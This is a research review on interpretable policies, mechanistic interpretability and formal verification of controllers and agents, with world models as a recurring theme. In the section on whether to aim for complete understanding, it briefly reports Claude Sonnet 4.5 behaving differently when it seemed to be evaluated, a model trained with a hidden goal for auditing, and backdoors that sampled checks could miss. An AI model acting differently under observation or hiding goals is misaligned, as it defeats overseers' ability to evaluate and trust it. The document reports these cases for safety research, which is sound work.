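*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) applies the idea to much larger networks, but only to their attention heads. For each word in a text, an attention head assigns weights to the words it can draw on. Hayes and colleagues showed a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of these weights and asked it to write a Python function that predicts them from the text alone. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four language models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, cost roughly $150.

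A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of words, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the previous word and 0.2 to the first word, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is (0.8 + 0) / (1 + 0.2), or 0.67.

For 96 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and almost all of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. In TinyLlama, the average score was 0.28 for the program written for the head and 0.67 for the best program in the collection. The language model's programs were therefore often wrong about the heads they were written for, and the good scores came from choosing among many programs afterwards. Many heads mostly attend to the first word of the text, which is easy to describe.

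Hayes and colleagues then replaced some of the language models' heads with the programs and measured the effect on perplexity, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing between ten equally likely words. In the most favourable case they report, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16 per cent on average, which would take it from 10 to 11.6. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, they could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the heads without a significant loss.

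However, some of these heads were doing very little. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs. In GPT-2, deletion and replacement gave almost the same results on the multiple-choice questions until about half of the heads had been deleted or replaced. Replacement gave lower perplexity than deletion in GPT-2 and in the largest model, so the programs do capture something useful, but the 30 to 40 per cent figure is too high a measure of how much of the models' skill they explain.

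The programs also replace only part of each head. They predict which words a head attends to, but the network's own weights still determine what information the head takes from those words. The layers between the attention heads don't change either. The smallest GPT-2 model has about 124 million weights, and about 14 million of them determine where its heads attend. Programs for a quarter of the heads therefore replace about 3 per cent of the weights.

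### Planning inside a Sokoban agent

None of these networks is an agent. Researchers have come closest to reading an agent's policy from its weights with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a planner or world model. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. The researchers inspected every channel and worked out what most represent.

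| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the player | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The player's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

A high number at a square in a "push right" channel, for example, means that the network plans to push a box right when it reaches that square. Knowing this, the researchers could read parts of the planning method from the weights between channels. The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another path can take over. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

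Several experiments support this account. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 11 per cent, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41 per cent. The researchers could make the network take a different action of their choice 88 per cent of the time by changing the numbers in the box and player channels. After they multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths, the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The main findings held in four other networks they trained separately.

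Taufeeque and colleagues explain how an agent plans, but they don't extract its policy. They say they have "partially" reverse-engineered the network. Nobody knows what 21 of the channels do, and erasing the channels outside the plan still makes the agent worse. The researchers also don't provide a program that can play in the network's place, so there is no extracted policy to check against the network or prove things about.

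The weights that extend a path describe how each move changes a position, so they contain part of a world model. This result goes further than Richens and colleagues' theorem in one respect, because the researchers found the model in the weights themselves and found evidence that the network uses it to plan.

This work built on two earlier studies. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used simple classifiers, trained on the network's internal activity, to find its plan, and suggested that the network searches both forward and backward. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute. A decision tree that copied the network's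 behaviour might copy the circles too, even though a tree gains nothing from the extra time.

### Mazes and chess

In the best-known study of a maze-solving agent, Mini and others (2023) found channels that track the location of the goal, and could partly control where the agent went by changing them. As with the Sokoban work, this explained only part of the policy.

In chess, research has concentrated on whether networks look ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) credits Jenner and others with evidence from 2024 that a move-choosing network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network in Leela Chess Zero has also learned general preferences about moves, which can override its look-ahead. Predictions based only on the look-ahead algorithm would therefore get some moves wrong. A full account of the policy has to include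 the preferences and explain when they override look-ahead.

The same paper cites Nikankin and others, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method. A language model that adds correctly may therefore contain nothing like the adder MIPS extracted. A faithful program for such a model might be a long list of special cases, which is what critics of extraction expect for more complicated skills.

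### Whether to aim for complete understanding

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025) states that the understanding needed to formally verify large, general AI systems is "well beyond the current capabilities of mechanistic interpretability". Its many authors include Michaud and Tegmark, who helped develop MIPS. The paper describes MIPS as a glimpse of what a solution might look like. Its other example is a proof about the accuracy of a single-layer transformer, which researchers completed only with great difficulty.

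Sharkey and colleagues also ask how much of what a real network does can be expressed cleanly in code, and how long that code would be. Agents pose a further difficulty, because most of the research explains a single prediction, while an agent's abilities often involve many steps. The later work on transformers and Sokoban makes real progress on both problems, but only for small networks or parts of larger ones, so it gives no reason to revise the judgement about large systems.

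Researchers disagree about whether a complete understanding of neural networks is worth pursuing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes both sides. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and others favour "pragmatic" interpretability. They argue that researchers can make AI safer without fully understanding it, and should choose problems on which they can measure progress today.

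One of the survey's examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when there were signs it was being evaluated. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this and suppressed it, which let them see how the model behaved without it. They didn't need to know how the rest of the network worked. In another example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it, so they could compare the teams' methods.

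Gao defends the "ambitious" view that partial understanding can't rule out failures or deception that nobody has thought to look for. He proposes starting with loose standards for explanations and tightening them as methods improve. A strict standard would require the parts of the network in an explanation to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this. Barez and colleagues add that a detailed analysis of the largest models takes a lot of resources and is sometimes infeasible. They rate the ambitious approach low on scalability but high on robustness to deception, and the pragmatic approach high on scalability but medium on robustness to deception.

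Gao is right that partial understanding isn't enough to prove an agent safe. If a verifier can't interpret part of the network, it has to allow for any output from that part, much as Dalrymple and colleagues' world models allow for anything a person might do. The proof then works only if the parts it can interpret limit the damage those outputs could cause. In the Sokoban network, three-quarters of the channels have been explained, but the rest feed into the same calculations as the plan, so there is no obvious limit.

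Complete understanding is a sensible aim for a small controller, where a method like MIPS can sometimes recover the whole program, but it isn't realistic for every network. For large language models, the pragmatic approach has a better record of useful results, although those results aren't proofs. Designing networks to be readable might eventually offer a middle way, but Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether this can lead to complete understanding.

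Any attempt on a large network would need automation, which has its own risks. According to the survey, a language model that writes the explanations can repeat the same mistake across all of them, and people may trust the results because they look thorough. Programs are safer than English descriptions in this respect because researchers can run them and compare them with the network. Hayes and colleagues did this and discovered that many of their programs fitted another head better.

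Such comparisons can still miss a component that matters only in rare situations, such as a backdoor. The survey suggests having experts also check a random sample of the explanations, for example 5 per cent. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often the explanations are wrong, but if the only wrong explanation is the backdoor's, the experts have a 95 per cent chance of not looking at it.

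## Whether an interpretable policy can be proved safe without a world model

Whether people can prove an interpretable policy safe without a world model depends on what the safety specification restricts. An output specification restricts the agent's actions given what it has observed, such as "never open both valves at once". An outcome specification restricts what happens in the world, such as "never hit anything". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, people can verify only output specifications.

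### A car that brakes at 40 metres

A car travelling at 20 metres per second has a policy of braking fully as soon as an obstacle is 40 metres away. At speed v and constant deceleration a, a car stops in v²/(2a) metres. On a dry road, where a might be 6 metres per second squared, the car stops in 33 metres. On a wet road, where a might be 4, it needs 50 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, or 32 kilometres an hour.

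The same fully readable driving policy can lead to a safe stop in one case and a crash in another. Reading the policy is enough to prove that the car brakes whenever an obstacle is within 40 metres, but determining whether the car then stops safely or crashes requires a model of the road.

One can prove, without knowing the road, that the car stops in time if its deceleration is at least 5. But the proof uses the laws of motion, and somebody still has to check that the car decelerates at least this fast on real roads. The laws and the deceleration condition together form a very small world model. It can be small because the policy is readable and depends only on distance. If a neural network decided when to brake from camera images, the proof would also need a model of the images the camera could produce.

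A stricter output specification that avoids the world model, such as braking at 50 metres, still relies on an unstated assumption about friction, because that distance is right only if the deceleration never falls below 4 m/s². Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. The braking example makes this convincing here. One of their near-term proposals, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, also relies on knowledge of the world. The proof concerns the machine's outputs, but biologists have to know which sequences are dangerous.

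### Which of VIPER's proofs used a model

Bastani and colleagues proved properties of both kinds about the decision trees that VIPER copied from other controllers.

| Property | Nodes in the tree | Model of the dynamics | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong: small changes in the state don't change the action | 769 | None | 3 seconds per state |
| Simplified Pong: the player never loses | 31 | Exact | Under 5 seconds |
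| Cart-pole: the pole stays up for 10 steps | 3 | Linear approximation | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole: the system settles at its target | 3 | Polynomial approximation | 3.9 seconds |

Only the robustness proof in the top row needed no model. It establishes how far the inputs can change from a given state before the tree picks another action. This doesn't show that the action is good, since a Pong tree that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust. Bastani and colleagues' tree for Atari Pong was readable and had a perfect score in testing, but they write that they could not verify correct play because they had no model of the game's dynamics.

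Readability did make the robustness proof faster. With a comparable network and the same five states, Reluplex, a 2017 tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

The proof for simplified Pong covers games of any length. The ball starts in the upper half of a screen 20 units high and moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it returns to the upper half within 40 steps unless the paddle misses. A general-purpose solver checked every possible case over those 40 steps. Each return puts the ball back in the upper half, where it started, so the same proof applies again.

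The solver at first found a case in which the paddle missed. Bastani and colleagues could fix this by adding a test to the tree, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. Whether a readable policy can lose therefore depends on the world it acts in, just as the safety of the braking rule depends on the road.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Researchers can also use mechanistic interpretability directly in proofs, without first rewriting the network as a program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

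The attention head in the transformers gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of one in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 12 gets nearly twelve times as much as 10.

One can prove the transformer's exact accuracy without understanding any of this by running it on all 16.8 million sequences. If each sequence had ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10^18 sequences. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs. One uses the transformer's structure to show that if the transformer is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. Still shorter proofs use the way attention grows with the size of the number. The table gives averages over the 151 transformers. The last column shows how many numbers one would still need to describe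 the transformer's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about its structure.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use how attention grows | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model and gave weaker guarantees, though better understanding could partly make up for this. One version of the shortest proof guaranteed only 35 per cent accuracy. Gross and colleagues doubled that figure, with a proof of about the same length, by using the fact that some parts of the model's calculation barely vary.

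The main obstacle to proving a policy safe is the small part of the network that nobody can explain. A proof has to assume that these unexplained pieces combine in the worst possible way. In one case, this made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

This is an achievement for interpretability, but it doesn't remove the need for a world model. Finding the largest of four numbers is arithmetic, so the specification concerns only outputs, but the accuracy figure still assumes that every sequence is equally likely, which is a small assumption about the world. Average accuracy is also a weak safety specification, because a guarantee of 95.3 per cent leaves about 790,000 sequences that the transformer might get wrong.

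Later work has tried to automate these proofs, which researchers had to design by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length for networks that had learned group operations, a type of algebra. It then proposes building proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activity across many layers of a network as a combination of separate features. If ε is the error in this description at one layer, the error at the next is at most

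K × ε + (new error),

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and every layer adds the same new error, the bound after ten layers is 1,023 times that error. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives useful bounds within some single layers but none for the whole model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find a smaller circuit inside a vision model and prove that the two agree throughout a continuous region of inputs. Within that region, such a proof could replace the sampled fidelity figures that made Farooq and Iqbal's bound useless, but it would still cover only outputs.

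### Checking a network that nobody can read

With a world model, a verifier can check outcomes even if the policy is not interpretable, usually by reachability analysis. The verifier starts with a box containing every possible starting state, computes a box that must contain every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats. If no box contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the number of steps checked.

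For example, suppose a braking car is between 39 and 41 metres from an obstacle, its speed is between 19 and 21 metres per second, and it loses 0.6 metres per second in each tenth of a second. In a simple model that updates ten times a second, the distance is between 36.9 and 39.1 metres after one step, and the speed is between 18.4 and 20.4 metres per second. The box formed by these ranges includes a car at 36.9 metres moving at 18.4 metres per second, which is impossible because only the fastest car could have got that close. Such impossible states accumulate, so a verifier can fail to certify a safe controller.

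*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested a new verifier, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. Four of the specifications were false, and the table shows the other eight.

| Task | Variables in the state | Steps | CLIPPER, seconds | Fastest of five other tools, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| TORA, an oscillating cart | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
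| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not certified | Not certified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not certified | Not certified |

So it is possible to prove that a neural cruise controller keeps its distance for 50 steps without interpreting the network. But these are small systems with known equations, and even here no tool could certify the quadrotor. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) also notes that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

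A controller is easier to prove safe if it is designed for the verifier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers made of small lookup tables, which divide the possible states into cells and assign one fixed action to each. People would struggle to read them, but software can work out the action for every cell exactly. When verification fails, the method looks for earlier actions that would have avoided the danger and changes only the cells involved.

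Their cruise-control task has the same structure as the braking example. From some combinations of distance and speed, braking comes too late, so changing the last action before the crash does not prevent it. The method repaired and certified a controller in about 2 seconds when given the boundary of this set of combinations, and in about 19 seconds when given only the definition of a collision, with full braking as the only repair. The certificates hold for unlimited time because the set of reachable states eventually stopped growing. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes tools of this type as fundamentally limited to finite periods, which seems too strong given this result.

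Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers for a docking task from the same competition as CLIPPER's. This suggests that a suitable design can help, although the two studies may have used different starting states.

In another task, the original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the controller, and the whole process took 42 seconds. The violation may have been a rare danger that the runs missed or an impossible state that the approximation included. The runs can't show which, because they establish with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of runs end in an accident.

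A world model can also turn an outcome specification into an output specification. *Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a proof that a range of actions is safe in each state. From that proof, the method derives a condition on the network's outputs, and any network that meets the condition is safe for unlimited time. For the car, engineers could use a model of wet roads to work out when it must brake. They could then check each new controller against that condition without returning to the model. The proof would still depend on the model being right about wet roads.

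### How errors in the model weaken the proof

A proof about outcomes can be no more reliable than its world model. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the error rate per step and n is the number of steps, even rare errors weaken a proof that covers many steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes and 36,000 in an hour.

| Chance of an error per step | Guarantee over 1,000 steps | Guarantee over 36,000 steps |
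|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 70% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 96% |

These are lower limits because the proof counts every error as a possible accident. Most errors would probably be harmless, but the proof can't show which ones.

The bound fits errors that newly occur at each step, such as a sudden gust of wind, but many errors in a model last much longer. If a model assumes dry roads and 5 per cent of journeys are on wet ones, the proof is valid for dry journeys of any length but guarantees nothing on the wet ones. Engineers can cover wet roads by letting the deceleration take any value from 4 to 6. The verifier would then correctly reject the rule of braking at 40 metres. If they also allow for ice, with a deceleration of 1, the car has to start braking 200 metres away.

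A readable policy can reduce how much of the model must be accurate, but it doesn't avoid this weakness. The safety of the braking rule still depends on friction, even when the rule is readable.

### Which specifications favour which route

Developers may need neither a readable policy nor a world model to enforce a simple ban on certain outputs. A short program can check each command and block the forbidden ones, whatever agent produced them. A readable policy is more useful for specifications that compare the agent's choices across many situations, such as robustness or the absence of a backdoor. A program that checks one command at a time can't establish either property.

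The world model is the better choice when outcomes depend on a few variables with known equations, as in cruise control. In such cases the agent can stay a black box, and making it readable would mainly save computing time.

In larger systems whose rules are known, a proof may need both an interpretable policy and a world model. In Nim, for example, a short proof from the rules covers the winning policy for any number of heaps of any size. A verifier who didn't know a network's policy might have to check the network position by position.

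If nobody can model the outcome, as with a drug's long-term effects on a patient, neither approach can prove the policy safe. A readable policy still has some value, because a doctor could notice a rule that raises the dose as the kidneys fail, though the doctor would be relying on an informal model of the body.

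## What comparisons within one domain show

An obvious test of whether a world model or a policy is easier to obtain in a domain is to produce both for the same task, on the same budget, and compare them. The studies that come closest to this each vary something else. In the largest, a coding agent always writes the policy directly, sometimes with a world model to read and sometimes without.

### Writing a policy with and without the rules

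Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, asked the coding agent Codex, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to write policies for 16 simulated tasks. Four are battles in the video game StarCraft, in which each unit acts on what it can see. In four others, groups of agents coordinate their movements or messages. The rest are four grid puzzles and four tasks that involve landing a spacecraft or walking on two legs.

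Codex worked under two conditions. In one, it could read each environment's source code, which is a complete and readable world model. In the other, it had only a description of the task and of the policy's inputs and outputs. In both, it could test and revise its policies using up to 1,600 episodes per task, but it couldn't train a neural network. It made three separate attempts at each task.

| Task | Trained network | Written without source code | Written with source code |
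|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 units against 9 (wins) | 95% | 79% | 85% |
| StarCraft, 6 units against 24 (wins) | 0% | 94% | 99% |
| Four grid puzzles (average success) | 28.5% | 100% | 100% |
| LunarLander without wind (reward) | 228 | 291 | 290 |
| Walking on easy ground (reward) | 209 | 236 | 296 |
| Walking on rough ground (reward) | −96 | −28 | −13 |

The networks in the table learned by trial and error without a world model. The policies written with source code beat them in 15 of the 16 tasks, all but the battle of 8 against 9. They also needed much less experience. In a puzzle where the player must fetch a key and unlock a door, Codex reached an 80 per cent success rate after about 1,800 steps. DreamerV3, a method that learns a neural world model, took 400,000. But DreamerV3 did better than Codex on both walking tasks. The comparison with the networks slightly favours Codex, because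 its scores are the best from repeated tests during development, while the networks' scores come from the end of training.

Access to the source code raised the average score in eight tasks, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. This is weak evidence that access helps. With three attempts per condition, all eleven differences are smaller than 1.5 times their standard errors, and if increases and decreases were equally likely, at least eight of the eleven would be increases about 11 per cent of the time. Language-model usage cost an average of about $14.50 per task with access to the source code and $9.30 without it.

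The differences may be small partly because Codex was never really without a world model. The source code of these environments is public, so GPT-6 Astra may have seen it during training. Codex could also learn how each environment behaved by experimenting.

### A kitchen where the rules made the difference

The source code mattered much more when Codex couldn't experiment. In one set of kitchen tasks, a simulated robot arm has to operate a microwave, a kettle, a light switch and a sliding cabinet. Codex had only recordings of the robot, with few examples of complete success. The policies it wrote with the source code finished all four jobs in 92 per cent of episodes, compared with 3 per cent for those it wrote without it. This difference is far too large to be chance, even with three policies per condition.

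Zhang and colleagues describe how one of the successful policies was built. The recordings show when the robot scored a point but not which object earned it. They also include actions that earn nothing, such as turning a burner. The source code gives a target position for each of seven objects and counts an object as done once it is close enough to that position. Codex applied this test to every recorded moment, cut the recordings at each completion, and grouped the pieces by the object completed at the end of each.

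For example, in one recording the robot finished with the microwave at step 51 and a burner at step 120. In another, it finished with the microwave at step 45 and the kettle at step 87. Both recordings have the same score at step 60. Codex could use the rule to identify which one shows how to move a kettle.

So the most useful part of the source code was probably the definition of success, not the physics. This matters for comparing the routes because a definition of success is closer to a specification than to a world model. Someone could have given Codex that definition without any of the code that simulates the robot.

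In one grid puzzle, Codex did use a fact about the world. The player has to cross four rooms and sees only nearby squares. The source code shows that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so once the player has seen a gap, the rest of that wall must be solid. Policies that used this rule took 28.4 moves on average, compared with 34.4 for policies written without the source code, and both kinds always succeeded.

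Someone writing a policy can use a few such facts from a world model and ignore the rest, but a safety proof must cover every rule that could lead to an accident.

### Policies that are code but hard to read

Some of the programs are easy to follow. The one for the battle of 6 against 24 has about twenty lines. The units make a few fixed opening moves, then all move in the same direction until an enemy is close or 12 steps have passed, and then attack nearby, weak enemies. The trained network never won this battle, so a short policy existed that two million steps of training had failed to find. But the opening moves would make little sense on a different map.

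Other programs are readable only line by line. In another battle, one type of unit retreats from an enemy that comes within 2.8 units of distance, or within 5.7 just after firing. Anyone can follow this rule, but a reader can't tell from the program why those distances are right.

Readability was worst in tasks that need precise control of a body. Codex worked only from recordings in these tasks, as it did in the kitchen. The table compares average scores with the best average from any of six existing learning methods. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance.

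| Tasks | Best existing method | Written policies |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through mazes | 62 | 177 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 63 | 72 |
| Kitchen | 54 | 90 |
| Running, hopping and walking robots | 81 | 60 |
| Robot hand | 35 | 17 |

For the running and hopping robots, Codex often resorted to regression. The program stores many recorded states with the actions taken in them, finds the stored states most like the current one, and calculates an action from those. One hopping policy uses 48,000 stored examples. It is an executable program without a neural network, but reading it means reading the examples, which no person can do. The successful kitchen policy described above also chooses its movements by looking up similar recordings. So the policy that is the clearest success for source code is only partly readable, because people can follow the order in which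 it deals with the objects but not how it moves the arm.

A copy of a policy chosen for how well it matches recorded actions can still perform badly. For one walking policy, Codex picked the version that best matched the recorded actions in states that led to high rewards. When that version ran on the real task, the robot ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Codex could adapt a policy when the world changed. Codex received the new source code and had to revise its policy once, without running anything. In a puzzle with moving obstacles, the original policy succeeded 15 per cent of the time in a smaller room with random starting positions, and the revision raised this to 100 per cent. Results in StarCraft were mixed. When the units in the battle of 8 against 9 could see further, the original policy won 98 per cent of battles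 and the revised one won 71 per cent. Reading the complete source code of both the world and the policy wasn't enough for Codex to predict that its change would do harm.

### A maze with both a model and a policy

Codex produced both a readable world model and a readable policy for one task, which is to steer a point through a large maze by accelerating it and then keep it near a goal. Codex could read the source code but not run it, and it had about four million recorded steps.

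Codex first fitted a simple equation to the recordings that predicts the next velocity from the current velocity and the chosen acceleration. According to this model, slowing from 5 units per second to 0.25 takes about 20 steps and 0.48 units of distance. Codex used this to write a policy that brakes before each turn. It then tested nine candidate policies in the model from 2,970 recorded starting points, with the effect of acceleration at its fitted value, 10 per cent higher and 10 per cent lower. It kept the policy with the best worst-case result. In the real maze, this policy scored 240, while the best existing method scored 89.

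The world model was clearly shorter than the policy, and fitting it took a standard calculation. It doesn't describe what happens when the point hits a wall. This gap does no harm for a specification such as "never touch a wall", because a proof only has to follow the point up to the first contact. The proof would still need a bound on the equation's errors, which Codex didn't establish. This is a single policy for a very simple world, but it shows how a rough world model can guide the choice of policy.

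### A planner against a readable policy

Factory scheduling allows a different comparison, because its world model is exact and does not have to be learned. Each job consists of operations that have to run on particular machines in a fixed order for known times, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. *Scheduling That Speaks* uses a search program to write policies that choose one of five standard rules at each step, such as "take the job with the most work remaining". Each policy takes as input five numbers between 0 and 1 that summarize the state of the factory.

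One of the published policies has two tests. The first is

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0,

where LD measures how unequal the machines' loads are, AM is the share of machines available, AO is the share of operations available, and JD and ST measure how unequal the remaining jobs and operations are. If the test succeeds, the policy takes the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise a second test of the same form chooses between the job with the fewest operations left and the job with the shortest next operation.

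Suppose LD, AM and JD are 0.5, AO is 0.1 and ST is 0.9. The first test gives −0.98 and fails. The second gives 0.06 and succeeds, so the policy picks the job with the fewest operations left. If ST falls to 0.85, the second test gives −0.01 and the policy switches to the job with the shortest next operation. A person can check any decision with a calculator but would struggle to predict one just by looking at the values.

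The table shows how much longer the schedules were than the best known ones, on a standard set of problems.

| Jobs and machines | Planner with the exact model | Readable program | Network choosing among the same rules | Best single rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 0.02% | 9.1% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 30 and 20 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| 50 and 15 | 0.0% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| 100 and 20 | 3.9% | 1.0% | 7.1% | 7.7% |

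The readable program did no worse than a network that had the same inputs and choices, but it usually did much worse than a planner. It beat the planner only on the largest problems, where the planner's one-hour limit was probably too short. Networks that build whole schedules instead of choosing among rules also beat the program on every problem size in this set except the largest. The program's small vocabulary makes it readable but probably also limits how well it can perform.

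"Policy" is also a slightly loose term for these programs, because the researchers fitted a new one to each problem, which took about 22 minutes, and tested it on that same problem. The results therefore don't show that one readable program can run a factory whose orders change every day.

*Scheduling That Speaks* includes a proof that deeper programs, with more tests in a row, can get closer to the best possible policy. The proof gives a theoretical bound, which assumes that each test shrinks the region of similar states by a fixed factor. When five numbers describe a state, it takes five halvings to halve a region in every direction. All the experiments used a maximum depth of four, so they don't measure how much an extra level improves performance. The researchers also didn't test whether people find deeper programs harder to read, although they reasonably expect it.

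### Whether the world model has to be code

A third group of comparisons concerns only the world model. Rodionov's earlier puzzle-playing agent wrote its world model as a program, but it was unclear how much this helped. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of the agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3.

The first version keeps a description of the game in English. The second also has to maintain a program that simulates the game. The third gets repeated instructions to simplify the program. The fourth also gets fixed templates and checking software, and has to make the program reproduce every recorded screen exactly. All four can write and run short pieces of code at any time. The table shows their scores, where 100 means completing every level about as efficiently as people do.

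| Language model and effort | English only | With a program | With simplification | With exact checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 41 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 59 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73 | 70 | 73 | 75 |

Requiring a program didn't reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. The version with exact checking always came first, though sometimes by a small margin, and it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the English version. Using a better language model usually made more difference than the choice of version. In a later trial with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the English version completed all 183 levels and scored 96, while the checked version scored 99 and used more than three times as many tokens.

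An agent that only has to play well therefore doesn't need a code world model. For a safety proof, an English description isn't enough, because a verifier can't run it. Here the result is more encouraging than Rodionov's conclusion suggests, since the version that maintained a checked program lost no performance by doing so. If this holds elsewhere, using a code world model takes roughly two or three times the computing but doesn't weaken the agent.

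These results support only limited conclusions because each version played each game once, and scores on a single game can vary enormously. The checked version scored 5 on a game where it scored between 48 and 100 in the other three settings. The games were also public before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have been in these models' training data. Finally, no version wrote down its policy. The language model still chose the actions, so the experiment compares ways of obtaining an interpretable world model but doesn't test how to obtain an interpretable policy.

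### Imitating a network or searching a model

Two studies of control tasks bear on the choice more directly. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2018), Hein, Udluft and Runkler looked for policies in the form of short equations. They used genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines equations and keeps the best. In one search, they scored equations by how closely they imitated a neural network that already did the task well, and in the other by how much reward they earned inside a world model learned from recordings.

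Searching with the world model gave better policies than copying an agent on all three tasks: driving a car up a hill, balancing a pole and running a simulated industrial plant. A search that rewards imitation may use a short equation's few terms to match decisions that don't matter. Weighting the important decisions more heavily, as VIPER does for trees, might have narrowed the difference. The learned world model was made of neural networks, so the study is evidence for using a world model rather than copying an agent, but not necessarily for using a world model that people can read.

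SINDy-RL, which Zolman and others introduced in 2024, produces both a readable world model and a readable policy. It first fits an equation for how the state changes, using only a few terms from a list of candidates such as x, x² and sin x. A neural network then learns a policy, partly in simulations run with this equation. Finally, the method fits a second short equation to the network's actions. The researchers tested it on standard control tasks and on controlling fluid flow, and report policies far smaller than the original networks.

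This shows that both an interpretable world model and an interpretable policy can be obtained for some physical systems with a few well-chosen variables. It doesn't show which is easier to obtain, because the policy equation copies a network trained with help from the world model. The work of obtaining the policy therefore includes the work of obtaining the model.

### What exists in each kind of domain

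The table combines these results with the earlier ones. Its last column lists comparisons that none of the studies discussed so far has made.

| Domain | Readable world model | Readable policy | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Language models write nearly perfect programs when they have the rules and nothing is hidden | People derived an exact one for Nim. Rules that imitate chess beginners are poor | A code world model and an extracted policy for the same game |
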